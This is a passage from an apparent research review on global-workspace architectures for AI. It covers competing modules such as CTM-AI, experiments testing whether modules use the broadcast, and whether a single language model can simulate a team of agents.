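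This version is easy to train but, like soft attention, excludes no module. A stricter version lets only the *k* modules with the highest scores write. Both versions take less computation than having all the modules exchange information in pairs. For 1,000 modules, pairwise exchange means computing a million weights, while a workspace with eight slots needs 8,000 for writing and 8,000 for reading.

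With a workspace, ten modules trained on Atari games scored a median of 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on a second game they learned afterwards. Goyal and colleagues attribute these gains to better transfer between the games and less forgetting. On a task of following a hidden object through a video, a transformer with a workspace found the object 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary transformer, a difference within the margin of error. The "modules" in the workspace transformer were input positions that all used the same parameters, so they weren't specialists in any strong sense. The Atari result is better evidence for combining modules with a workspace, though the networks were small and the games were simple.

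### Five methods that resemble it

Several common methods select among parts, and people sometimes describe them as a competition for attention. They differ from a workspace in what they select and where they send the result.

| Method | What it selects | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Contents that modules have already produced | Every module |
| Attention in a transformer | A mixture of information from many positions | One position; each has its own mixture |
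| Expert routing | Sub-networks, before they produce anything | The token being processed |
| Majority voting | The most common finished answer | The user |
| Debate | The better case, usually after several rounds | The debaters read every argument; a judge often decides |
| A manager | A worker for each task | The manager, and anyone it informs |

Attention is the mechanism easiest to confuse with a workspace, since Goyal's network uses the same mathematics. But in an ordinary transformer, each position can draw on a different mixture of information, whereas all the modules around a workspace read from the same few slots.

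Majority voting can give the opposite result from a workspace. Suppose three modules in a self-driving car signal that it should continue and a fourth detects a child in the road. A vote would keep the car moving, but a high enough bid from the fourth module would take over the workspace and stop the car. This helps only if the bid is accurate. If the fourth module constantly raises false alarms, voting is safer.

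Debate also broadcasts to every participant, but without a workspace's tight limit on how much is shared. If ten debaters each write a page, everyone has ten pages to read, and each new debater adds another. In a workspace, the amount each module receives stays the same however many modules compete.

A central manager, like the scheduler in Hearsay-II, can choose which module to use. Blum and Blum object that a manager would need information about which modules have the skill and time for a problem, and this is often the hardest thing to find out. Bidding avoids this by having each module rate its own relevance. But all the modules have to do some work before the system can choose between them, and most of that work goes unused. Delegating takes less work when a manager already has the information it needs to choose a module.

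### Whether a bottleneck helps

A bottleneck has three plausible benefits besides reducing computation. It keeps the system coherent, because all the modules respond to the same content. The Blums point out that a stage with room for every processor's chunk would leave the system with nothing to focus on. The bottleneck also forces modules to develop a common code, so that an alarm has the same effect whether it comes from sight or hearing. And because little can get through, training has to favour information relevant to the task.

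A narrow workspace discards information, but it can still improve performance if its width is right. Goyal's group tested different widths on a task of predicting how balls bounce, and measured how well the network distinguished the balls from one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. Nobody knows how to calculate the right width for a general intelligence.

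Defenders can reply that in the Conscious Turing Machine, every processor stores the chunks it has submitted and can resubmit those that lose the competition. Processors that often exchange useful results also form direct links, so they no longer need the shared workspace to communicate with each other. The Blums use this to explain why riding a bicycle takes less attention with practice.

The reply is weaker when two facts matter only in combination. A mild rash and a recent holiday may each deserve a low bid, even though together they point to a tropical disease. Chance helps, because low bids sometimes win. If C and D in the earlier example held these two facts, both would reach the stage within 20 rounds about 77% of the time, and every module would then have both facts. With millions of processors, this could take far longer. A unified model with both facts in its input can compare them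 directly.

The human bottleneck, like the brain's modules, may exist partly because long nerve fibres take a lot of resources to grow and maintain, so it doesn't show that a machine would benefit from having one.

### From conscious access to intelligence

Global workspace theory tries to explain conscious access, or what information a person can report, keep in mind and use as they choose. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something in this sense is the same as having it enter the workspace. Someone could accept this and still doubt that a workspace makes a machine more capable.

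Dehaene and Naccache think the workspace evolved so that specialised processors could combine in new ways for new tasks, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes attention as the policy for admitting information to the workspace, and working memory as the ability to keep it there and manipulate it. A general intelligence probably needs both abilities, but it might get them in another way, such as through a chain of thought.

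Blum and Blum go further and offer their machine, which has no central manager, as a framework for building general intelligence. CTM-AI is a working system that follows their design. Blum and Blum prove that a module's chance of reaching the stage is proportional to its bid. Their theorem doesn't establish that the bids are accurate or that any module has a good idea to offer, because both depend on the modules and how they learn.

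## Systems built from competing modules and what they achieve

*CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that implements the Blums' design with language models as the modules. Both Blums were on the team. The system detects sarcasm and humour in video clips, uses software tools and operates websites.

### How CTM-AI runs a competition

A processor in CTM-AI is a language model with its own memory and a restricted view of the problem. For a clip from a television show, one processor gets the muted video, another the soundtrack and a third the transcript. For tool use, each processor controls a single tool, such as a weather service, and a task has about six processors on average. For websites, the three processors get the page's code, a text outline of its contents and a screenshot. In most of the tests, the processors are copies of the same model, usually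 Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different inputs.

Each round has five steps:

1. Every processor writes a short finding, at least one follow-up question for the others, and marks from 0 to 1 for the relevance, confidence and surprise of its own finding.
2. The system adds these into a score: relevance + confidence + 0.2 × surprise.
3. It draws one winner at random, with better odds for higher scores.
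4. If the winner's score is above a threshold, its finding becomes the output. Otherwise, the system copies the finding into every processor's memory.
5. The winner forms links with other processors that scored well. Linked processors answer each other's follow-up questions directly, and the next round begins, usually up to a limit of three.

In one clip, the transcript contained only a simple command. The transcript processor won the first round with a request for more context. The video processor responded that Monica looked shocked and Joey was shirtless in the kitchen, and the interpretation began to lean towards sarcasm. In the third round, the soundtrack processor supplied the tone of voice, and the interpretation changed to sincerity, which was correct.

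The draw differs from the Blums' tournament, where a module's chance is its share of all the bids. In CTM-AI, processor *i* with score *s*ᵢ wins with probability

*P*(*i*) = e^(*s*ᵢ/*β*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/*β*)

Suppose three processors score 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9. The Blums' rule would give them a 43%, 32% and 24% chance of winning. With *β* = 1, CTM-AI's rule gives nearly the same odds, but with *β* = 0.1 the top processor wins 98% of the time. The choice of *β* therefore determines whether lower-scoring processors have a real chance.

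Getting honest bids is harder, because if every processor gives itself 0.9, the scores can't separate good findings from bad ones. CTM-AI's prompt therefore reserves 0.9 for answers backed by specific evidence and places routine answers between 0.4 and 0.7. In the Blums' model, processors learn from their mistakes to bid more accurately. CTM-AI never changes its weights and instead adds text to the processors' memories during a task.

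A round with *K* processors and *L* links takes 2(*K* + *L*) model calls: *K* for the findings, *K* to ask every processor the winner's question, and 2*L* for exchanges over the links. Three processors with one link need eight calls. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues say that the scores from the first step are enough to decide the links, which would save *K* calls. Many of the calls run in parallel, so a round takes about as long as three calls in a row.

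The total still grows with the number of processors. In a trial with 512 of them, a single question took about 1,022 calls and 931,000 tokens. The Blums' theory allows for ten million processors, which at the same rate would use about 18 billion tokens per question.

### Competition or extra calls

CTM-AI got 72.28% of answers right on MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset of 356 clips. A single Gemini model that received the video, sound and transcript together got 71.91%, a difference of about one clip. On UR-FUNNY, a set of 992 clips from TED talks, CTM-AI scored 72.13% for recognising humour and the single model scored 70.70%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this difference could also be due to chance. CTM-AI made about 10 calls per sarcasm clip and 17 per humour clip, while the single model made one.

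The results also depend on the underlying model. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, CTM-AI raised accuracy on sarcasm from 54.8% to 66.8% but lowered it on humour from 70.2% to 66.6%.

CTM-AI gained far more on StableToolBench, which tests how well a system uses several software tools together, and WebArena-Lite, which tests tasks on websites. Yu and colleagues compared it with other ways of organising the same Gemini model. The table gives each score with the average number of model calls in brackets. Tool and website scores are percentages of tasks completed, and clip scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

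| Method | Sarcasm | Humour | Tools | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 71.7 (1) | 70.8 (1) | 32.9 (5.2) | 12.1 (7.7) |
| Majority vote | 69.3 (3) | 58.7 (3) | 38.1 (16.5) | 20.7 (28.6) |
| Central controller | 55.6 (13) | 54.6 (13) | 56.5 (14.7) | 16.4 (38.4) |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 72.0 (10.1) | 67.6 (10.2) | 58.3 (19.4) | 20.0 (31.3) |
| CTM-AI | 72.2 (9.7) | 72.1 (17.0) | 62.9 (12.5) | 25.1 (38.2) |

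Extra calls alone don't explain CTM-AI's gain on the tool tasks. Majority voting made more calls than CTM-AI but gained only 5 points over the single model, compared with CTM-AI's 30. But a central controller, which splits up the task and combines the answers, gained 24 points. Mixture-of-Agents, where each layer of agents reads everything the previous layer wrote, gained 25. So most of the improvement didn't require a workspace. CTM-AI led Mixture-of-Agents by about 13 of the 291 tasks and used a third fewer calls.

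On website tasks, voting accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and CTM-AI's remaining lead is seven or eight tasks out of 171. CTM-AI made more calls than voting did, so some of that lead may come from the extra computation.

The clip results lack the most useful comparison, which is running the single model ten or seventeen times on the full clip and combining its answers. Each voter in the table had only the video, the sound or the transcript.

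Yu and colleagues also disabled parts of CTM-AI, and these tests give better evidence for competition. When they chose the winner at random instead of by score, F1 fell from 72.2 to 66.8 on sarcasm and from 72.1 to 66.1 on humour. Always choosing the lowest score reduced F1 further, to 62.9 and 53.1. On sarcasm, removing the links lowered F1 by 3.9 points, and removing the broadcast lowered it by 3.5.

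It is less clear that competing modules improve on a unified model. On sarcasm, CTM-AI scored 65.0 with one round, well below the single model's 71.7, then 69.8 with two rounds, 72.2 with three and 73.8 with four. Separating the picture, sound and words lowers performance at first, and the workspace needs several rounds to recover a loss that a model processing all three together avoids.

The experiments on tools also tested the Blums' objection to managers. CTM-AI completed 62.9% of tasks when processors scored themselves and 60.4% when a separate judge model picked the winner, so it can work without a manager, but the advantage is small. Another measure of the processors' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately but lowered the completion rate to 55.0%. Accurate bids may not be enough, perhaps because a finding can be correct without helping the other processors.

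Increasing the number of processors from 1 to 32 raised the average completion rate from 41.8% to 62.3% and the number of calls from 5.6 to 108. Going from 16 to 32 processors added only one percentage point to the completion rate. Each new processor also brought another tool, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise came from competition.

The most encouraging result for heterogeneous models came when Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, for the transcript and kept Gemini for the picture and sound. F1 on sarcasm rose from 72.2 to 78.1, higher than o3's score alone. o3's findings won only 22.5% of the time, but it produced better questions, such as whether a character had rolled his eyes, where the weaker model's question had been about the comedic tone. This is good evidence that a strong module can help weaker ones, though it comes from one small test.

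A workspace can't help when no module has the necessary information. In one humour clip, every processor kept generating questions about a facial expression that the video frames didn't show. The system formed more and more links in search of it and got the answer wrong.

### Other ways to build a workspace

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, proposes a system that would keep thinking between user requests. Two identical agents replying to each other soon fall into repetition and agreement, so the proposed system cycles through five agents, each with its own role and instructions. One agent retrieves memories, a second suggests several thoughts, a third scores them from −5 to +5, a fourth chooses the winner, and a fifth turns it into a reply if the system is ready to give one. Otherwise the winning thought goes into the shared memory and the cycle repeats.

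One agent produces all the rival thoughts, and another acts as a manager that can overrule the scores, so this only loosely resembles a competition among modules. CTM-AI comes closer, even though its processors are mostly copies.

Shang's most original idea is a remedy for repetition. The system groups recent thoughts by meaning and measures entropy *H*, which is low when the latest thought falls squarely into one group. It then adjusts how random the suggestions are:

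*T* = *T*₀ + *α*e^(−*βH*)

As *H* falls, the temperature *T* rises and the suggestions become more varied. But as written, the formula measures how clearly the latest thought belongs to a group, not how varied the recent thoughts have been. A system that moved quickly from one distinct topic to another would also get a low *H*, and the formula would make it more random even though its thoughts were already varied. Shang reports no experiments, so it is not yet known whether the design avoids repetition or improves any ability.

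Other researchers put the workspace inside a single network. A transformer stores keys and values for earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes how Fountas and colleagues used this store to build a Global Key-Value Workspace into pretrained language models. The method selects parts of the store, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all the parts. This improved reasoning, and selecting fewer parts kept much of the benefit of a full broadcast with less computation.

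This approach lets a workspace draw on everything a large model has already learned, but the competing parts are pieces of one model's stored calculation, not specialists. The narrower selection also seems to have saved computation while losing some performance, which is a weaker result than showing that a bottleneck makes a system think better. Huang and Wang give no figures for the improvement, so it's hard to compare it with what the same extra computation might achieve if used another way.

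*MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) changes attention by passing information through a central workspace made from a trainable memory of abstract concepts. Goyal and colleagues had earlier tried a workspace with two slots in an eight-layer language model. The model predicted the next word consistently better than the same modules did when communicating in pairs, but this was a weak baseline because the modules without a workspace had done poorly on that text.

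### A test of whether modules use the broadcast

Adding a workspace to a network doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to use it as intended. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Together they correctly answer "Where is the football?", but they fail when a researcher cuts the channel between them. The first module may have sent the holder's name, which the second used to look up the location. Or the first may have sent the finished answer, which the second repeated. Only the first arrangement combines information from both modules, but both would produce the same scores.

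He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, separate these possibilities with a transplant. They run the network on one story and replace a single internal message with the message that the same module produced for another story. The original story puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. In the donor story, Bill is the one with the football, and he is in the kitchen. After the transplant, the answer reveals what the receiving module did:

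| What the receiving module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Recombines it with its own memory | Hospital |

An ordinary swap of messages can't distinguish relaying from recombining, because both usually lead to the same answer. He and Wu therefore use only cases where all three answers differ. They first tried the test on small networks built to relay or to recombine, and it identified the mechanism correctly every time.

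The main models have 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads who holds what, another reads where people are, and the other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The modules go through four rounds for each word of the answer. In each round, they write messages, compete, and receive the broadcast, a weighted mixture of their messages.

Four trained models correctly answered 98% of new questions that required both kinds of fact. Switching off the workspace lowered this accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on questions that required only one kind by at most 2.3 points. After a transplant, the models gave the recombined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without one.

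The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When He and Wu left the transplanted message in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In another version, one message went to three modules that stored people's locations, colours and access rights. All three combined it correctly with their own stored data in 84% of cases. Sending one message to three modules is much closer to a real broadcast than sending it to one.

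The 97% would be less impressive by itself, because the design made relaying difficult. The module that had information about who held the football had none about where anyone was. He and Wu therefore trained eight more models in which one module had access to both kinds of fact and could compute the answer alone. These models also recombined in 97% of cases.

Training can also produce a relay. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their data. One model's receiving module had unreliable records during training, so it learned to depend on the other module for the whole answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace. The transplant showed that the model trained with unreliable records relayed in 511 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. Four more models, trained with unreliable records in only a quarter of their examples,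 also mostly relayed.

Two other models hardly used their broadcast. In each, one module could read every record, and the output could draw on the workspace directly. The models answered every new question correctly, but 2,017 of 2,048 answers stayed correct when He and Wu erased the broadcast. Replacing it with one from another story changed none of the 2,048. The module with access to every record had worked out the answers by itself, so a builder who wants modules to cooperate may have to withhold some information from each one.

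He and Wu's results support broadcast more than competition. They also removed the competition between modules by fixing each one's share of the broadcast at one-fifth and leaving the last fifth empty. The models still recombined the messages with their own knowledge.

The test would be useful for CTM-AI. Removing its broadcast lowers the sarcasm score, but that would happen whether the processors reasoned from the winning finding or merely repeated it. The prompt gives each processor the earlier answers to the same question, which makes repetition easy. Transplanting a finding from a different clip could help distinguish reasoning from repetition.

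### Smaller workspaces and noisy broadcasts

A workspace also gives a system a single point of failure. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained agents to move around a small grid, remember two cues and report each one later. With all four workspace slots, the agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of trials. Accuracy fell to 28.1% with two slots and 0% with none.

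The zero was inevitable because Phua had blocked every other route by which the cues could reach the agents' decisions. The fall at two slots is more interesting but ambiguous, because Phua reduced the workspace after training. It shows that these agents had come to rely on four slots, but agents trained with two might have learned to manage. The slots also filled in a fixed order, so Phua tested capacity and broadcast but not competition.

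The damage from noise was more surprising. Noise in the workspace at only about 4% of the signal's strength cut accuracy from 100% to 75%, and at 10% the agents were close to guessing. The broadcast spread the errors along with the information, and adding noise during training barely helped.

Agents with an extra module that monitored the workspace stayed above 80% accuracy even when the noise reached 50%. But they remained robust when Phua switched that module off, so something else about their design or training probably protected them. CTM-AI has a simpler safeguard against bad broadcasts on the clip tasks, a prompt instructing each processor not to let the others override clear evidence from its own input.

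### How large and varied the tests are

He and Wu's main models handle stories about four people, four objects and four places. They are deliberately small, so that researchers can account for every route that information can take. Kimi K2 has about 145,000 times as many parameters. He and Wu also ran the transplant on an ordinary pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a point where it looks up a name in a table. Recombined answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. The method can therefore work in larger networks, but its results there are less clear-cut.

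CTM-AI works with real video and realistic websites, but it completed only a quarter of its website tasks. Fable 5.2 achieved far more when it built an operating system with its team of subagents. The comparison is unfair to CTM-AI's design because Yu and colleagues mostly used a small model from 2025, but their results can't show that a workspace would improve a system as strong as Fable.

The tests are also narrower than they look. Yu and colleagues chose a suitable group of processors for each kind of task and wrote separate instructions for turning the winning finding into an answer. In the instructions for humour, they listed techniques such as wordplay and counted audience laughter as strong evidence of a joke. A workspace should be most useful when nobody knows in advance which module will matter, and a test with three processors that all have relevant information hardly covers that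 case.

Some evidence suggests that a workspace helps less as the underlying model improves. CTM-AI raised the tool-use scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by about 30 points on average, but those of its reasoning version by only about 17. With CTM-AI, the reasoning version did worse than the plain version on two of the three sets of tasks. The benefits of reasoning and a workspace seem to overlap here, although Yu and colleagues think they add up. The improvement from adding o3 is evidence against a shrinking benefit, and we can infer little from either result about models as strong as those of late 2026.

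## Whether one large model could simulate the competition in principle

Most of CTM-AI's processors are copies of one model with different inputs. Perhaps one large model could simulate the whole competition by itself, without separate copies. The answer depends partly on what "simulate" means.

### Three meanings of "simulate"

In the least demanding sense, a model simulates a system of modules if it gives the same answers to the same questions. How it arrives at them doesn't matter, so a large enough table of stored answers would qualify.

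Running the same steps as the modules is much more demanding than matching their outputs. Some part of the model's calculation has to correspond to each module, these parts have to produce rival results, and the winning result has to affect what the others do next. He and Wu's transplants test for some of this, because swapping one message for another should change the answer in a predictable way. A model that only matches outputs might fail this test, and would probably stop matching if someone retrained one of the modules.

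A language model can also simply write about rivals, for example by producing a convincing argument between a cautious engineer and an impatient manager. A single calculation produces both characters' lines and may be biased towards a particular ending from the start, so the text doesn't show that separate processes were competing. Writing the argument may still improve the model's answer, since the model can use any considerations it has written down.

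A machine with human-like output only needs to match outputs, while a machine organised like a mind has to run the same steps.

### Ten modules inside one network

The simplest argument that one network can run the same steps as a system of modules is that the system is already one network with most of its connections missing. With the modules side by side, each layer of the wide network contains the matching layer of every module. The weights inside each module keep their values, and the weights between modules are zero.

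The network also needs a few connections for the competition. Let *g* be 1 if a module has won and 0 if it has lost, and let *m* be one number in its message, between 0 and a maximum *M*. Then

relu(*m* − *M*(1 − *g*))

equals *m* for the winner and 0 for a loser, where relu is a standard function that turns negative numbers into zero. Ordinary units can work out *g* by comparing bids, as long as the bids aren't almost equal, and a knockout among ten modules takes four rounds of comparisons. The network can then add up the messages, of which only the winner's is left, and send the result to every module.

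The drawback is the size of the wide network. Ten modules of a billion parameters each have ten billion parameters. But in a dense layer every input connects to every output, so a layer ten times as wide has a hundred times as many weights. A dense network wide enough for all ten modules has about 100 billion parameters, of which 90 billion are zeros. It would take about 200 billion operations per token, compared with 20 billion for the modules alone.

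Sparse connections avoid this extra storage and computation. The software stores only the blocks of weights that aren't zero and skips the other multiplications, much as a mixture of experts skips unselected experts. But then the "one large model" is ten modules with a shared channel. The argument shows that the two designs overlap, but it doesn't show that an ordinary dense model can do without modules.

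A dense network could also put the 90 billion idle weights to use by letting modules share neurons. *Superposition of many models into one* was an early version of this idea, in which Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in one set of parameters and could train each of them for thousands of steps without much damage to the others. *Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates how many small networks of width *d* fit into a large one of width *D* if only *z* of them are active at a time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the maximum is

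*T* = *D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

In the example, *D* is ten times *d*. If one module is active at a time, about 100 would fit, using every parameter. With two active, the number falls to 25. With ten active, the formula gives one, because modules that share neurons interfere with one another, although ten would fit side by side without sharing. The derivation assumes that *z* is small, so the last figure shows only that the method has stopped being useful. Sharing neurons therefore suits a router that activates one module at a time, but not a competition, where every module has to run before it can bid.

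So far this section has considered only which weights exist. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction successfully with weights set by hand, but its networks were small enough for a laptop and left little room for sharing. There is no particular reason to expect training to set 90 billion weights to zero, and even when Mittal and colleagues fixed the boundaries between modules, the modules often failed to divide the work. The best possible dense network of 100 billion parameters must be at least as good as the ten modules, because it includes them as a special case, but training may not find it.

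### One model that takes every role in turn

Another argument is that an unmodified network could simulate the competition by playing the competitors one at a time. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider teams whose agents all use the same language model and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the procedure. They prove that any given record of the team's work, including every message and tool result, is as likely when one model takes each role in turn as when separate copies do.

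The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. A tool always does the same thing when it gets the same input.
2. The rule that decides who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
3. The model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction on the steps. Both versions start with the same task. If their histories match so far, the rule selects the same role in both. The same model then gets the same instructions and history, so each possible message has the same probability. If a tool is used, it returns the same result, so the histories still match after the step. They therefore match to the end.

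This result is correct and almost obvious, because the separate agents were all copies of one model. Each copy carries only text from one call to the next, so it makes no difference which copy reads the text. The result is still useful because it covers the steps as well as the final answer. A workspace built from copies of one model, as CTM-AI mostly is, can run on a single copy if the software manages the turns and random draws in the same way.

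Turn-taking can also require less computation. Suppose a history grows by 1,000 tokens at each of ten steps. If a different agent reads the whole history at each step, the ten agents process 55,000 tokens in total. One model that stores its calculations for earlier tokens processes each token once, or 10,000 in total.

Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took team procedures designed by two automatic methods, AFlow and their own OneFlow, and ran each one both ways. The scores are percentages, and the last row is the total cost of all six tests.

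| Test | AFlow, separate | AFlow, one model | OneFlow, separate | OneFlow, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
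| Cost | $6.28 | $4.09 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

The paper describes single-model execution as matching or slightly exceeding the teams. This is accurate for OneFlow but overstates the results for AFlow, which lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA and about 2 on MATH and DROP. The theorem can't explain these gaps because the experiment didn't quite meet its conditions. In the proof, each role sees exactly what the separate agent would have seen, but the experiment used one long conversation with each new role's instructions added at the end, so later roles could read everything that came before.

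The savings are also estimates that assume ideal reuse of stored calculations. When the team measured real reuse on the open model Qwen3-8B, AFlow's procedure scored higher on HumanEval with one model (90.5% against 86.8%) but took almost as long (53.5 seconds against 55).

The theorem doesn't cover teams that combine different models. In a pilot, Xu and colleagues let AFlow combine GPT-4o mini with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the mixed team did about as well as the best team built on either model alone. They still expect well-designed mixtures to be valuable and say that a single model can't simulate them, because different models can't share stored calculations. But that limitation would only make simulation require more computation. The proof itself fails because, with two models, the probability of the next message depends on which one is writing.

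Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, sets stricter conditions. A team can become a single agent only if its members can act in sequence, share their whole history and use the same model. Li therefore rules out debates, independent parallel attempts and private information, while the theorem of Xu and colleagues covers debates with a visible history. The two differ mainly because Li takes a single agent to be one model with one continuous context. In Li's experiments, that model did the whole team's work in a single call. If the software can choose what the model sees at each call, most of Li's exclusions no longer apply.

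Li also found a practical limit on how many roles one model can choose from. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the right skill from a list more than 90% of the time when there were up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time when there were 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. Newer models probably do better, but the result supports the Blums' doubts about managers. Having all 200 roles bid would avoid the choice but require at least 200 calls.

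### Five hard cases

| Difficulty | Principle or cost? | Does a larger model help? | Does a chain of thought help? | Does distillation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training data | Principle, if the model never learned the material | Only with training on that data | No | Partly |
| Shared errors | Principle, for roles with identical weights | Fewer errors, but still shared | It catches some | Only if training keeps the disagreement |
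| Parallel processes | Cost | No | Yes, by taking turns | It may save the turns |
| Private information | Principle in one context, small cost in several | No | No | No |
| Fixed steps in one pass | Principle | Slowly | Yes | No |

Distillation means training one model to imitate others.

If one module was trained on a hospital's records and the single model wasn't, telling the single model to "act as the hospital's specialist" won't supply the information in those records, and neither will letting it think for longer. Adding parameters would make room for the knowledge, but the model would still have to learn it from the records or from the specialist.

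Distillation can transfer some of what a team does to a single model. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of Qwen3-32B debate problems, then trained smaller models on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This improved the smaller models by 4.8% on average, slightly less than running a full debate would have. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing from debates with more than five agents and sometimes got worse, while one with 8 billion kept improving a little up to 20 agents.

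Most of these teachers shared the same weights, so they had little separate knowledge to pass on. When Luo and colleagues used teachers from different model families, two of their training methods raised one score only from 69.1 to about 69.7. That is hardly evidence that one model can absorb several different ones without loss, though the small gain may reflect the test more than distillation. A student also learns to match the team's outputs, and may do so without running a competition.

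Suppose three advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single adviser. When one model plays all three advisers, the error rate falls somewhere in between, because different instructions and random choices produce some variety but the blind spots are the same.

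In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had language models play seven roles, such as a cautious one and a risk-taking one, and choose between three policies. On a scale where 100% means that all seven roles prefer the same policy, agreement on child welfare averaged 70.9% when one model played every role and 46.1% when seven different models did. On housing, it fell from 46.0% to 22.9%. These differences suggest that instructions alone don't create fully separate points of view. But Sela used only one small model for the uniform team and matched the seven different models to roles that suited them, which probably widened the gap. The questions also had no right answer, so more disagreement doesn't mean fewer errors.

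This limit applies to one set of weights playing seven roles, not to single networks in general, because a larger network could hold seven different sets of weights side by side. Distillation could also teach a model several distinct ways of thinking. But Luo and colleagues' method keeps only the reasoning behind correct answers, which may remove some of the variety that made the team useful.

In principle, one model can imitate ten simultaneous processes by advancing each in turn, switching between them more often if they interact often. The main drawback is that this is slower. Ten roles that each need two seconds take 20 seconds in sequence, which doesn't matter for a mathematical proof but is far too slow for braking a car. Running ten copies of the model at once restores the speed but brings back the separate processes that the single model was meant to replace.

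The software has to hide each role's answer from the roles that come later, or their attempts and bids won't be independent.

A model that can see every role's secrets may write a convincing negotiation, but the parties in it have no secrets from each other. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested the difference this makes using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now very old models. In one version, a single model knew both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation. In another, each character had its own copy of the model and couldn't see the other's goal. The characters achieved their goals significantly more often in the first version, and the conversations read more naturally.

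In a third version, separate copies of the model played the characters but could see each other's goals. This worked about as well as a single writer for finding a mutual friend, but significantly worse for haggling over a price. The single writer had removed some of the conflict as well as the secrecy, since its characters always reached a deal, whereas separate characters tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

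When one model plays both roles in a shared context, one role's secret can always leak into the other's lines, because attention never entirely excludes any position in that context. A larger model may be better at keeping the secret out, but it cannot rule out a leak. Separate calls to the same model, each given only one role's information, avoid the problem with little overhead.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. The version with 1 billion parameters can perform at most 4,490 basic operations in sequence, and the version with 27 billion at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its limit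 is only 2.6 times as high. Extra width raises the limit very little because a network can add numbers in pairs, so adding up twice as many takes just one more round.

One pass through a large model could simulate a competition with a few rounds, but not an open-ended one, where each broadcast may trigger another round. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that, with realistic numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that ordinary computers solve quickly, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it.

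*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) contains a likely example. The model gets two chains of arrows in jumbled order and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. If a standard conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for chains of every length. With a chain of thought, the model can write down one point after another. It still has to learn this method in training, and according to the paper's subtitle, reinforcement learning teaches it "only with the right data".

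A chain of thought removes the limit in theory. If its length can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve more problems as their chains get longer. For example, for inputs of length *n*, transformers with chains that grow as *n*^2.02 can solve problems that those with chains growing as *n*² can't. Looped models can get extra steps without writing anything.

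These theorems even imply that one model could simulate a rival with different weights, if its input described the rival completely. But the simulation would be absurdly long. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that a chain of *T* steps can simulate any logic circuit with *T* gates. A module with a billion parameters performs about 2 billion multiplications and additions per token, and each of those takes many gates. The model would therefore need to write far more than 2 billion tokens to reproduce one token of the module's output this way.

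## Whether trained models already contain a workspace and rival voices

Even if a model could run a competition between modules, it may never have learned to do so. Researchers have looked for signs of such a competition in the vectors that pass through a model's layers and in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They found something that works much like a workspace in the vectors, and what reads like an argument between several people in the text. They have not yet found separate modules that compete in either place.

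### The Jacobian lens

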